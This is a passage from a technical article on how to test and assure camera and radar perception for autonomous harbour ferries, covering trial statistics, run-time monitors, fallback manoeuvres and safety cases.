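In one of the nine staged Autoferry scenarios from Norway, the prototype ferry lay at a dock where buildings hid two approaching boats. In another, the boats made much the same approach while the ferry waited in the middle of the channel with a clear view. Comparing the two runs isolates the effect of the buildings, which would be difficult with ordinary traffic. *Heterogeneous multi-sensor tracking for an autonomous surface vehicle in a littoral environment* (2022) used the recordings to score each sensor separately and in combination, and found that the ferry could not rely on a single sensor in either of the two test areas.

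The recording periods total about five hours, all in daylight. Nine scenarios are enough to find weaknesses in a tracker but far too few to estimate how often it would lose a boat in service.

Boats missing from the reference list can also distort the score. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) tested a coastal radar with two boats that carried receivers, used AIS for the other vessels, and assumed that no others were in the area. If a kayak had been there, missing it would not have lowered the tracker's score, and detecting it would have counted as a false alarm. A camera or an observer on shore can help check that the list is complete.

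For safety, some trials use simulated boats instead of real ones. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) describes a small uncrewed vessel that avoided virtual obstacles while sailing off Barbados. An older avoidance method had 29 near misses and the new one had none. Because the obstacles were virtual, the trial tested steering in real water but not whether a camera could detect other boats.

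### Supervised operation and the missing failure counts

In supervised operation, the autonomous system controls the ship and a person can take over. This type of trial is the closest to normal service, but it has the weakest ground truth. If the perception module misses a boat that passes at a safe distance, the supervisor has no reason to act, and the miss goes unrecorded. Counting interventions can also overstate errors, because a supervisor may take over from a system that was about to act correctly.

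The best-known public trial took place in Trondheim in September and October 2022. Over three weeks, the ferry milliAmpere 2 made almost 500 trips on a 100-metre crossing and carried more than 1,500 passengers, according to *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected data on how passengers and safety operators perceived trust and safety. *The autonomous urban passenger ferry milliAmpere2* (Eide, Breivik and colleagues) presents test results on five topics, including autonomous navigation and risk assessment. Neither abstract gives the number of encounters, undetected boats or interventions.

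The MF Estelle in Stockholm has operated under supervision for longer. According to Vision Systems Design, in early 2024 one crew member was on board to monitor the equipment and intervene if necessary, and staff on shore also watched. The operator has also started and supervised a crossing from a control centre in Trondheim, about 600 km away (New Atlas, *Electric ferry remotely operated from more than 370 miles away*). That crossing demonstrated remote supervision, but neither article reports how many boats the ferry met or how many its sensors missed.

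On the Norwegian ferry Bastø 6, a project combined data from cameras, radar and AIS into one traffic picture and showed it to the navigators. DNV's project description reports that the installation and demonstration were successful but gives no detection results. One aim of the project is to develop a framework for documenting how safely such systems perform.

These projects had other aims, such as studying passengers or demonstrating that the technology works, so the missing figures don't imply that the modules performed badly. But an outsider cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of trips and passengers. A report would at least need to give the number of encounters, the conditions, and the number of missed or late detections, and explain how anyone would have noticed a miss.

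### What a run without failures proves

A perception module can detect every boat in time during a trial and still have a failure rate above zero. One that misses one boat in 1,000 on average will often get through 100 encounters without a miss.

If *p* is the chance of failure in one encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

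The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher failure rate, a run without failures would be even less likely. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The module needs 2,995 encounters (about 3,000) without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

If milliAmpere 2 had met exactly one boat on each of its trips and detected all of them in time, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. The ferry in the earlier example may miss no more than one encounter in 10,000. Showing this would take 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 60 trials of the same size. A ferry that meets 10,000 boats a year would need three years to reach that number.

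A single miss makes the trial longer. The upper bound after one failure is about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 encounters in all. The developer cannot validly avoid this by stopping the count at the failure, fixing the fault and leaving the miss out of the total.

A module also has to be considerably better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If it misses exactly one encounter in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a miss. If it misses one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

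### Regular boats, new software and fair weather

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the encounters are independent, the module stays the same throughout, and the conditions match those in service. Real trials rarely meet any of these requirements in full.

**Dependence.** A harbour ferry meets the same boats repeatedly. Suppose it has 3,000 encounters, 50 with each of 60 boats. If the module recognizes a boat once, it will probably recognize it the next day too, so later encounters add less information. The correction for repeated images of one boat applies approximately here too. With a correlation of 0.1 between encounters with the same boat, the 3,000 encounters count as about 510 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the result for each boat never changes, they count as only 60, and the bound is 5%. Trials on several routes, in different seasons, would include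 more unfamiliar boats.

**Changed software.** A developer who retrains the detector after every 500 encounters will have used six versions by the end of the trial. Even if no version missed a boat, the latest has only 500 encounters of its own, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its miss rate. The earlier encounters count only if the developer can show that the new version is at least as good in the same situations.

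If the developer kept the raw sensor data, they can run the new version on the old recordings. This works well for testing the detector, but less well for testing the ship as a whole. If the new version detects a boat early enough that the ferry would have slowed down sooner, the recording still shows the view from the path the ferry originally took.

Crews tend to postpone trials in bad weather, sometimes for safety. Suppose all 3,000 trial encounters take place in clear weather, but 5% of encounters in service will be in fog. The trial then puts no limit on the failure rate in fog. If the module misses every boat in fog, its overall failure rate could be as high as about 5.1%, which is 51 times the trial's upper bound of 0.1%.

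The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute's *Enabling Harbor to Harbor Autonomous Situational Awareness in Sea Ice Conditions* (2023) describes studies of sensors and AI in winter sea conditions as scarce. A developer can either sail in these conditions with extra safeguards or exclude them from the system's operational design domain.

### Weighting failures by the operational profile

When a trial contains too much of one condition and too little of another, the developer can estimate the failure rate in each and then weight the rates by how often the conditions occur in service. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, use this principle to estimate how often a classifier gives a wrong label:

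*λ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *λ*ᵢ

Here *λ* is the overall failure rate, *w*ᵢ is the share of inputs in service that fall into group *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the failure rate in that group.

Each group in their method is very small, containing only one image and copies of it altered too slightly to change the correct label. To estimate how common each kind of image is, the software uses a neural network to compress each image to a few numbers, then measures how densely the compressed images cluster around each point. It also tests how often small random changes make the classifier fail and averages the results, giving common kinds of image more weight.

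The weights can change the estimated failure rate considerably. In a simple example with artificial data, the average failure rate was 0.30% when every group counted equally and 0.49% with realistic weights, because the failures were concentrated where inputs were most frequent. On a collection of handwritten digits, the weights lowered the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle. It followed a set route through a virtual copy of a laboratory wave tank and had to recognize six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The training images came from a larger virtual pool, so that the detector could not simply memorize the tank. For the safety argument, they counted only the first image of each object, because later frames of the same object are not independent.

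The study estimates errors in labels but leaves object position, detection timing and tracking, which a ship would also need, to future work. Its small random changes to pixels resemble sensor noise more than fog or dusk. It also assumes that the collected images reflect the operational profile, although the researchers point out that developers often collect balanced data instead. A ferry developer would do better to derive the profile from traffic and weather records, which doesn't require labelled images.

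The calculation is simple with a few broad conditions instead of many tiny groups. Suppose a ferry has the following profile and failure rates per encounter.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Night | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Fog | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.48% |

Fog accounts for only one encounter in 20 but for about half of all failures. Halving the failure rate on clear days would reduce the overall rate to 0.44%, while halving the rate in fog would reduce it to 0.36%. If the ferry stays in port when there is fog, the rate for the remaining encounters is 0.24%.

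The total also depends on an accurate profile. In an autumn with 10% fog and 75% clear days, the same module would fail in 0.73% of encounters. The ferry can therefore miss its requirement for a season even if its annual average meets it.

The example also helps to plan the trial. If 1,000 encounters follow the profile, only 50 are in fog, and the estimate of the total has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The most efficient plan gives each condition a share of the encounters proportional to

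*w*ᵢ √(*λ*ᵢ(1 − *λ*ᵢ))

That means about 495 encounters on clear days, 292 at night and 213 in fog. The standard error then falls to 0.16 points for the same total number of encounters. This plan requires the developer to guess the failure rates beforehand, but a rough guess is enough to show that the trial needs more encounters in fog than normal weather would provide.

### Adding simulated results to the estimate

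Two hundred encounters in fog may take years to collect, while a simulator can produce thousands overnight. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine the two. The simulated results form a prior, an estimate of the failure rate before the trial, and the real encounters then update it. One simple version, which uses a beta distribution for the failure rate, gives the estimate

(*δs* + *x*) / (*δm* + *n*)

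where the simulator produced *s* failures in *m* encounters, and the trial produced *x* failures in *n*. The weight *δ* lies between 0 and 1. At 1, a simulated encounter counts as much as a real one, and at 0.01, a hundred simulated encounters count as one real one.

Suppose the simulated fog is too thin, and the module fails in 1% of simulated encounters (100 of 10,000) but 5% of real ones (3 of 60). The table shows the result for several weights, with the day and night figures from the example above.

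| Weight of a simulated encounter | Estimated failure rate in fog | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.28% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.29% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 0 (real data only) | 5.0% | 0.48% |

When simulated encounters count as much as real ones, the sea trial hardly affects the estimate, even though it is the only evidence from real fog. If the failure rate at sea stayed at 5%, the developer would need 30,000 real encounters in fog before the estimate rose to 4%. Even if each simulated encounter counts for a tenth of a real one, the estimate stays close to the simulator's figure because there are so many simulated encounters.

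The same problem is harder to notice when nothing fails. A developer with no failures in 2,900 simulated encounters and 100 real ones could apply the 3/*n* rule to all 3,000 and claim a failure rate below 0.1%, but the real encounters alone only justify claiming a rate below 3%.

Averaging over more simulated runs does not remove a simulator's bias. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (Gezer, Moreau and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example, although it concerns ship motion rather than perception. It compared simulated and measured forces on a moored model ship in 44 wave tests. The simulator systematically overestimated the forces, partly because its data described a longer and heavier version of the ship, but it still captured how the forces changed from one sea state to another.

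Choosing the weight is the difficult step. It should be based on comparing simulated and real results in the same conditions, so a simulator that performs well in clear weather should not be given a high weight in fog on that basis. Sixty real encounters allow only a rough comparison. Zhao and colleagues note that the prior knowledge these methods need is hard to obtain for machine learning. They consider simulation arguably necessary, provided that developers can justify its accuracy, cover enough scenarios and validate it with at least some real tests.

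Since the right weight is uncertain, the developer should report the estimate for several weights, including zero. If the ferry meets its requirement only at a weight of 0.1 or more, the claim depends on the simulator, and an assessor can ask for evidence that the simulated fog is realistic.

The developer can also use simulated results only to choose which encounters to stage first, and leave them out of the estimate. A biased simulator may then waste some trial time, but it cannot make the failure rate look lower than it is, as long as the developer weights the trial results by the operational profile and also runs trials in the conditions that looked easy in simulation.

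## Monitoring the module in service and after updates

No test campaign covers every condition a ship will meet. The perception module can still be safe in an untested condition if other software, called a run-time monitor, detects that the module may be failing and the ship responds in time. In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) consider it infeasible to guarantee a trained model's performance in all situations, so they would require the system to recognize its limits and alert a person.

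Suppose dried salt on the lens causes a miss in one of every 5,000 encounters, as in the earlier example. A monitor that detects the salt nine times out of ten, early enough for a safe response, cuts the rate to one in 50,000. The developer then needs evidence that the monitor detects the salt that often and that early.

| Monitor | Input | Decision rule | Response | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
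| Camera health | Image statistics, or a network trained to find dirt | A statistic leaves its normal range, or dirt covers too much of the view | Clean the lens, ignore the dirty area, slow down | A thin film of salt changes the statistic too little; a dark quay changes it too much |
| Sensor disagreement | Tracks from camera, radar, lidar and AIS | One sensor tracks an object for several seconds and another that should detect it does not | Treat the object as real, slow down, alert the operator | Every sensor misses the same kayak; wave echoes cause false alarms |
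| Unfamiliar images | The image, or values inside the network | A score passes a threshold | Slow down, hand over | Harmless novelties raise alarms; a small object barely changes the score |
| Operational design domain | Wind, visibility, position, speed, equipment status | Any value passes its limit | Hand over, return to the dock or stop | Nobody measures the condition that matters |

The software also has to monitor its own data flow and response time, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). For example, if a camera feed freezes on a picture of empty water, the detector will keep reporting empty water.

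### Dirt, glare and obstruction

A camera health check can be as simple as one number per image. Costa de Oliveira, Niemi and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Camera Obstruction Detection Using Single Value Image Metrics and Data Augmentation*, found that even the skewness of the brightness values can reveal a partly covered lens. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is:

skewness = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ((*x*ᵢ − *μ*)/*σ*)³

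where *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, *N* is the number of pixels, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation. A dark smear in front of a bright sea adds a tail of dark pixels and lowers the skewness. A dark quay can do the same, so the developer has to set the threshold using images from the ship's own route.

Checks designed for fixed surveillance cameras often rely on a known background, which a camera on a moving ship does not have. But a smear on the lens usually stays in one place in the image while the scene moves behind it, which makes it easier to find.

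*SoilingNet* (2019), a study of dirt on car cameras, describes using dirt detection to start a cleaning system, switch off the perception software, or reduce confidence in its output. If the check also locates the dirt, the software can keep using the clean part of the image. In their obstruction study, Costa de Oliveira and colleagues suggest giving a degraded camera less weight when it conflicts with other sensors.

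Slowing down gains only a little time, because the other vessel is still approaching at its own speed. Suppose dirt halves the detection distance in the earlier head-on example from 500 m to 250 m. At 10 knots each, the vessels would meet 24 seconds after detection, but the manoeuvre must begin at least 30 seconds before they meet. If the ferry has already slowed to 5 knots, it has 32 seconds, which leaves two seconds to confirm the detection.

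### Disagreement between sensors

The basic warning sign is a radar track with no matching camera detection. An alarm based on this sign has to allow for what each sensor can be expected to detect, or every distant ship in haze would set it off.

This check can catch an object the camera missed only if another sensor detects it. If radar and AIS together detect 80% of the boats that the camera misses, the check can catch at most 80% of those misses. For kayaks and swimmers, the share may be close to zero.

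The check also raises no alarm when the camera detects a vessel but labels it wrongly. Comparing the vessel's labelled type with its movement can help, but this also produces false alarms. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a shore-defence study that used AIS tracks in place of radar, reports false-alarm rates of 4.9% overall and 12.3% for recreational traffic.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

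Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, tested a way to flag them for the Danish ferry GreenHopper. Their network sorts images into seven classes, including buoys, sailboats, and people or kayaks. From its raw class scores *f*ₖ, the software calculates an "energy":

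*E* = −log Σₖ e^(*f*ₖ)

If one class scores 10 and the other six score 0, the energy is about −10. If all seven score 1, it is about −2.9. A high energy means no class fits well, so the software flags the image. The best version for ship images also ran the network ten times with a random tenth of its units switched off.

When its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, this version also flagged 39% of the familiar ones. When the threshold was set to flag only 5% of familiar images, the monitor missed 31% of the unfamiliar ones. It would probably perform worse in service, because the unfamiliar images came from general collections of textures, house numbers and scenes, and an unusual boat would look much more like the training data.

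Success on everyday pictures also did not transfer to ship images. At the same 95% detection rate, one training change cut the false-alarm rate from 28% to 12% on a general image collection but raised it from 44% to 69% on the ship images.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that a detector may confidently assign a known class to an unknown object or ignore the object altogether. Labelling a drifting raft as a boat may do little harm, since the ship will avoid it anyway. But if the detector ignores the raft, it draws no bounding box, so a monitor that only scores boxes can't flag the error.

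*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should catch wrong outputs, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. The module may miss a kayak in low sun even though the scene resembles its training images, and it may easily detect a ferry whose new paint makes it look unfamiliar. Developers should therefore measure how many of the module's misses the monitor flags.

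Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tried a different alarm in *Foundation models on the bridge*. A vision-language model summarizes each camera image in one sentence, and another model converts the sentence into a list of numbers. The software compares this list with the lists for 1,000 normal images and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different.

The alarm flagged all ten test hazards, including a burning dock and floating containers. It also flagged about 4% of 100 normal images. The Wilson confidence intervals are 72–100% for detection and 2–10% for false alarms. The hazards were artificial and conspicuous. If the model left a swimmer out of its sentence, the swimmer could not trigger the alarm.

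### Leaving the operational design domain

Checking wind speed or position against a limit is easy, but the limit needs a margin. If a ferry needs ten minutes to reach a dock, the alarm has to come at least ten minutes before conditions become unacceptable. A visibility meter on board measures only the air around the ship, so it may give no warning of a fog bank ahead. Every reading can also be within its limit in a combination that nobody tested, such as low sun on a wet lens.

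Some monitors try to predict problems. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes one that forecasts a vessel's next state and checks whether it would be abnormal. In simulations of five vessels, the monitor achieved an AUROC of up to 99%, which is the chance that an abnormal case receives a higher score than a normal one. The monitor uses data on the ship's motion, so it would not detect that a camera had missed a boat.

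### How quickly false alarms add up

A monitor that runs once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about 1.4 false alarms a day. A supervisor responsible for ten ferries would receive about 14, or one every 100 minutes, from this monitor alone.

Suppose real problems occur once every 100 days and the monitor catches 90% of them. In 100 days, the monitor on one ferry produces 144 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in 160 is genuine. A supervisor may well have stopped taking the alarms seriously by the time a genuine one comes.

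The false-flag rates measured on images are much higher than 0.1%. At one check a minute, a 4% rate would mean 58 false flags a day, and a 39% rate would mean more than 560. Many would share a cause, since an unusual sunset can trigger flags on twenty checks in a row, but there would still be too many.

Requiring two flags in a row would reduce the 1.4 false alarms a day to about one every two years if the checks were independent, which they aren't. It would also delay each alarm by a minute, in which a ship at 10 knots travels 309 m. That delay is acceptable for detecting salt that builds up over hours. A check for a boat that the camera has missed has to run about once a second, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would produce 86 false alarms a day before any filtering.

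### Choosing a safe manoeuvre before a person takes over

Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels in which handing control to a person could be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified situations. The ferry in the earlier example had only 19 seconds between detecting the other vessel at 500 m and the latest safe moment to turn.

The ship must therefore be able to respond first on its own. Under the 2024 draft of the MASS Code, a ship outside its operational envelope was to "enter a predefined fallback state" and notify the operator. Stopping, the obvious fallback, can add to the danger, for example if the ship stops in front of another that cannot turn in time.

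Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could choose something better when the hazard depends on meaning, such as a flag that warns of divers below. After an alarm, their system works in four steps:

1. A neural network marks which parts of the camera image show water.
2. The software draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel, discards those that leave the water or pass too close to anything else, and numbers up to 15 of the rest on the image.
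3. The vision-language model describes the hazard and picks a path, or 0 to hold position. An invalid or late answer also counts as 0.
4. The vessel follows the path at 1 knot until the operator takes over with a joystick.

The study used 40 scenes from a Norwegian harbour. Ten showed a diver flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The flags and people were real, and an image generator added the fires and signs. At least 11 people judged the options in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed.

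| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the preferred choices | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, majority of three answers | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Immediate |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Immediate |

The best model still made an unacceptable choice in 13 of the 40 scenes. The 95% interval for its rate of acceptable choices (52–80%) overlaps the interval for holding position (31–60%), so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

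The models were better at describing hazards than at choosing a path. The fastest of the leading models scored 0.83 out of 1 for its descriptions in under six seconds, and a minute of reasoning raised the best score only to 0.87. Another language model graded these answers. The lowest scores were mostly for diver flags and people in the water, which the models often overlooked or mistook for buoys. Detectors are also most likely to miss small, faint objects like these, so the fallback is weakest on the same objects as the detector.

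In simulated escapes from the ten fires, the chosen paths put the vessel an average of 3.5 m farther from the fire after a minute, whereas keeping course brought it 4.3 m closer. The simulations started from rest, but a ship moving at 10 knots would travel 82 m during a 16-second wait for an answer.

Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on the water with a diver flag. Each time, the model chose a path after about 30 seconds, and an operator then took control safely. The team triggered the alarm by hand, so these runs did not test whether the ship would have detected the flag. The study covered one harbour and one forward camera, with no tests at night, in glare or in rain. Its models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

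### What retraining does to old evidence

Developers learn from alarms and operator takeovers where the module is weak, and they usually retrain the detector on those cases. The retrained network may behave differently on any image, including images the old one handled well.

| Change | What stays useful | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Recordings, labels and scenarios | All test sets by condition, degraded images, closed-loop simulation, critical staged encounters |
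| New confidence threshold | The detector's stored boxes and scores | Recall, false alarms per hour, tracking |
| New camera or lens | Test plan and scenarios | Side-by-side recordings, then all camera tests |
| New tracker | Detector scores for single images | Whole encounters and closed-loop simulation |

Retraining the detector also affects evidence about other parts of the system. A monitor that uses the detector's internal values needs a new threshold. A simulator that matched reality for the old detector may not match it for the new one, since the gap between simulation and reality at the Eindhoven junction was different for the small and large detectors. Developers should also reserve some of the encounters missed in service for the test set, because any used for training can no longer be used for testing.

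A better average can hide a new failure. Suppose a test contains 900 motorboats and 100 kayaks.

| | Motorboats missed | Kayaks missed | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 5 | 95.5% |
| New version | 18 | 15 | 96.7% |

A new version of the module can have better overall recall and still miss three times as many kayaks as the old one. Murray and colleagues name tracing such changes after retraining as one of the challenges for approval. The developer should therefore run the new version on old recordings and list every object that only the old version found. The new version can then run silently beside the old one in service before it takes over.

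All this assumes that the software stays fixed between releases. A system that learned while sailing would gradually drift from the one assessors had examined, and it would be hard to show that the changes had introduced no new risks. Murray and colleagues therefore consider learning during operation unrealistic for safety-certified vehicles at present. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for continuous assurance, including monitoring, because a one-time assessment cannot keep up with frequent updates.

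Even if the software doesn't change, its performance can also decline as a lens ages or a new type of boat becomes popular. Long-term records can reveal this. Suppose a ferry meets 800 boats a month, and its cameras normally fail to confirm 2% of them, or about 16. If the encounters are independent, the monthly count will usually fall between 8 and 24. A count of 40 would warrant an investigation, even if no single failure seemed serious.

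## Combining the evidence into a safety case

By the time a harbour ferry is ready for assessment, its developer has test-set scores, results from degraded images, simulation runs, trial records and a monitoring plan. Each partly shows whether the ferry will detect a boat in time, and a safety case connects them. The safety case starts with one claim about the ship, divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each directly, and states the assumptions behind every step. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

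### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of the safety case that covers a trained component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies its six stages to a car's stop-sign detector. The table applies the same stages to a ferry's camera detector.

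| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The ship's safety requirements; descriptions of the ship and its waters | Safety requirements for the detector, such as a distance and a time | The detector meets its share of the ship's requirements in these waters |
| 2. Requirements | The detector's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and for robustness to fog, glare and other conditions | A detector that meets these figures also meets the safety requirements |
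| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Development, internal test and verification sets, with a log of how the team made them | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Training | The development and internal test sets | A trained detector and a log of design decisions | The detector passes the internal test, and the team developed it in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | The detector and the verification set | Test results, plus mathematical proofs where feasible | The detector meets the requirements on images its developers never used |
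| 6. Deployment | The detector, the ship's hardware and a log of assumptions | Test results from the installed system | The detector still meets the requirements on board and throughout its service life |

In the road example, the first stage requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. The second stage replaces these three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is the least convincing step, because average precision is a poor safety requirement. Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to show that the threshold guarantees the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

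In the third stage, the developer has to record and justify each shortcut. The example uses German images for a car that will drive in Britain, images from a different camera than the car's own, and synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images. With these choices on record, an assessor can ask, for instance, for side-by-side recordings from the two cameras.

People outside the development team should collect the verification set, and they should include a higher share of difficult cases than occurs in service. The developer must therefore weight recall measured on this set by the operational profile to estimate recall in service. Mathematical proofs can show that small changes to an image will not change a network's output, but the methods cannot yet handle many industrial networks because of their size.

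In the last stage, the developer may have to compress the network to fit the onboard computer, which can reduce its accuracy. The developer then has to repeat the verification tests on that computer. If any stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one.

This process takes a lot of work. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, it produced 34 items of evidence for one pedestrian detector. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS as largely manual and focused more on development than on operation. AMLAS also covers only the trained component, so the ship needs a wider safety case around it.

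Paterson and colleagues name applications in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace, but none on ships. The closest maritime example is a talk by Murali (2026), a Thales UK safety engineer, titled *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*. The framework aligns the assurance of naval cameras and similar sensors with AMLAS. Its requirements become stricter as people move from approving the system's actions to supervising it, and it adds health monitoring and fault tolerance. It uses one hazard analysis for malfunctions and another for equipment that works as designed but in an unsuitable environment. The talk is evidence that a naval supplier finds AMLAS relevant, but the published summary gives no results to show how well the method works for a ship's detector.

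### A worked case for a harbour ferry

The top claim for the ferry in the earlier examples might be that, in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters within its operational design domain, the perception module confirms a boat on a collision course at least 30 seconds before the two vessels would meet. Five smaller claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
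| 1. Thirty seconds is enough to avoid a collision | Simulated manoeuvres, checked against turning and stopping trials | The ferry was empty in the trials and takes longer to stop when full | Stopping trials with a full load |
| 2. The module confirms boats in time in ordinary conditions | 3,000 independent encounters at sea without a late detection; recall by object type and distance | The trial is too small, and few of the boats were fast | More encounters, including staged high-speed approaches |
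| 3. It also does so in the worst fog, glare and darkness the ferry may sail in | Degraded images, simulated scenes, 60 real encounters in fog | The simulated fog is thinner than real fog | More encounters in real fog, or a rule that keeps the ferry in port |
| 4. The recordings and trials include every kind of craft on the route | A comparison of the test set with a traffic log | The log comes from AIS and the ferry's own detector, which both leave out some kayaks | A season's count by observers on shore |
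| 5. If the module degrades, the ferry slows or stops in time | Tests with salt on the lens; trials of the fallback manoeuvre | Engineers applied the salt, and real faults may look different | The share of misses in service that the monitor flagged |

Claim 4 differs from the others because a gap in the traffic log cannot cause a collision, though it does weaken the evidence for claims 2 and 3. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends putting such points in a separate "confidence argument", so that the main argument contains only what directly prevents an accident. Duties such as cleaning the lens would go in a third, operational argument, where the ferry's operator can find them.

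Hawkins also distinguishes two kinds of doubt. A video of the module missing a kayak is evidence that claim 2 is false, and the developer needs to improve the module or narrow the limits on where it may operate. If test images have leaked into the training set, claim 2 may still be true, but the test no longer supports it, and the developer needs a better test. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts doubts from six safety arguments into seven categories, which a developer could use as a checklist.

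The current evidence does not support the ferry's top claim. A run of 3,000 encounters without a failure supports only a miss rate below one in 1,000. That bound is ten times the limit, so the ferry could have a collision every ten years instead of every 100.

The developer could make a smaller claim for the first few years. If a lookout on board prevents nine out of ten collisions with boats the module misses, the ferry meets its safety goal while it collects more data. The lookout's success rate needs its own evidence, because those boats may also be hard for a person to see.

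The case is also less certain than any one of its claims. Suppose each of the five claims is 95% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 77% if the doubts are independent, and could be anywhere from 75% to 95% if they are not. Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole argument, but NASA (2016) found that such methods can give implausible results. Reporting which claim has the weakest support is more useful.

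### Tracing detector errors to hazards

Engineers often use a fault tree to find out how an accident could happen. They start with the accident and work back through its possible causes until they reach basic events such as a broken cable. Jungbauer, of the naval electronics company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, points out that with a neural network the analysis stops at a box labelled "AI error". Methods that show which parts of an image influenced the output can divide that box into specific weaknesses, such as relying on the texture of the surrounding water to recognize ships.

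In 2026, Simon Kupjetz of a Fraunhofer institute in Darmstadt presented a way to quantify such a chain. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box has a table of probabilities that depend on the boxes leading into it. Visibility, sea state and sensor condition affect the chance of a perception error, which affects the chance of a hazardous situation. The method then assigns each failure one of the four severity categories in MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, based on the failure's worst credible consequence.

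The error probabilities come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the detector gave each label to each type of object. The table also needs a column for objects the detector missed. Suppose the ferry's matrix gives the following miss rates.

| Type of craft | Missed in clear weather (95% of encounters) | Missed in fog (5% of encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorboat (90% of craft) | 1% | 5% |
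| Kayak (10% of craft) | 5% | 30% |

If the worst credible result of missing a kayak is a death, the share of encounters in the "catastrophic" category is

P = Σᵥ P(*v*) P(kayak) P(miss | kayak, *v*)

where *v* is the visibility, and kayaks are equally common in clear weather and fog. The result is 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30), or 0.63%. An analyst can then change one figure at a time. Keeping the ferry in port during fog lowers the share to 0.50% of the remaining encounters. Halving the miss rate for kayaks in clear weather lowers it to 0.39%, so better training data would help more than the restriction, even though the detector performs far worse in fog.

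The calculation is only as good as the matrix. Kupjetz trained a vision model on a public maritime dataset and took the probabilities from its results, leaving real sea-trial data and combinations of sensors to future work. The published summary gives no risk figures. There are several reasons why such probabilities may not carry over to a particular ship:

- **Different images.** The ship's camera, mounting height and traffic differ from those in the dataset.
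- **Frames instead of encounters.** The matrix counts images, so it does not show how many kayaks the detector misses for a whole encounter.
- **Rare combinations.** If the dataset has 20 kayaks in fog and the detector finds them all, the matrix gives a miss rate of zero, but the 95% upper bound is 14%.
- **A different mix of objects.** Suppose the detector labels 5% of kayaks as buoys and 95% of buoys correctly. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, 5% of the objects labelled "buoy" are kayaks. In a harbour with ten kayaks for every buoy, 34% are.

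The developer can solve the last problem simply by combining the rate for each true type with local traffic counts. The other problems require measurements from the ship itself, counted by encounter. Until those measurements exist, the developer can use the network to find which errors matter most, but should not present its totals in the safety case as the ferry's risk.

### When different tests share a flaw

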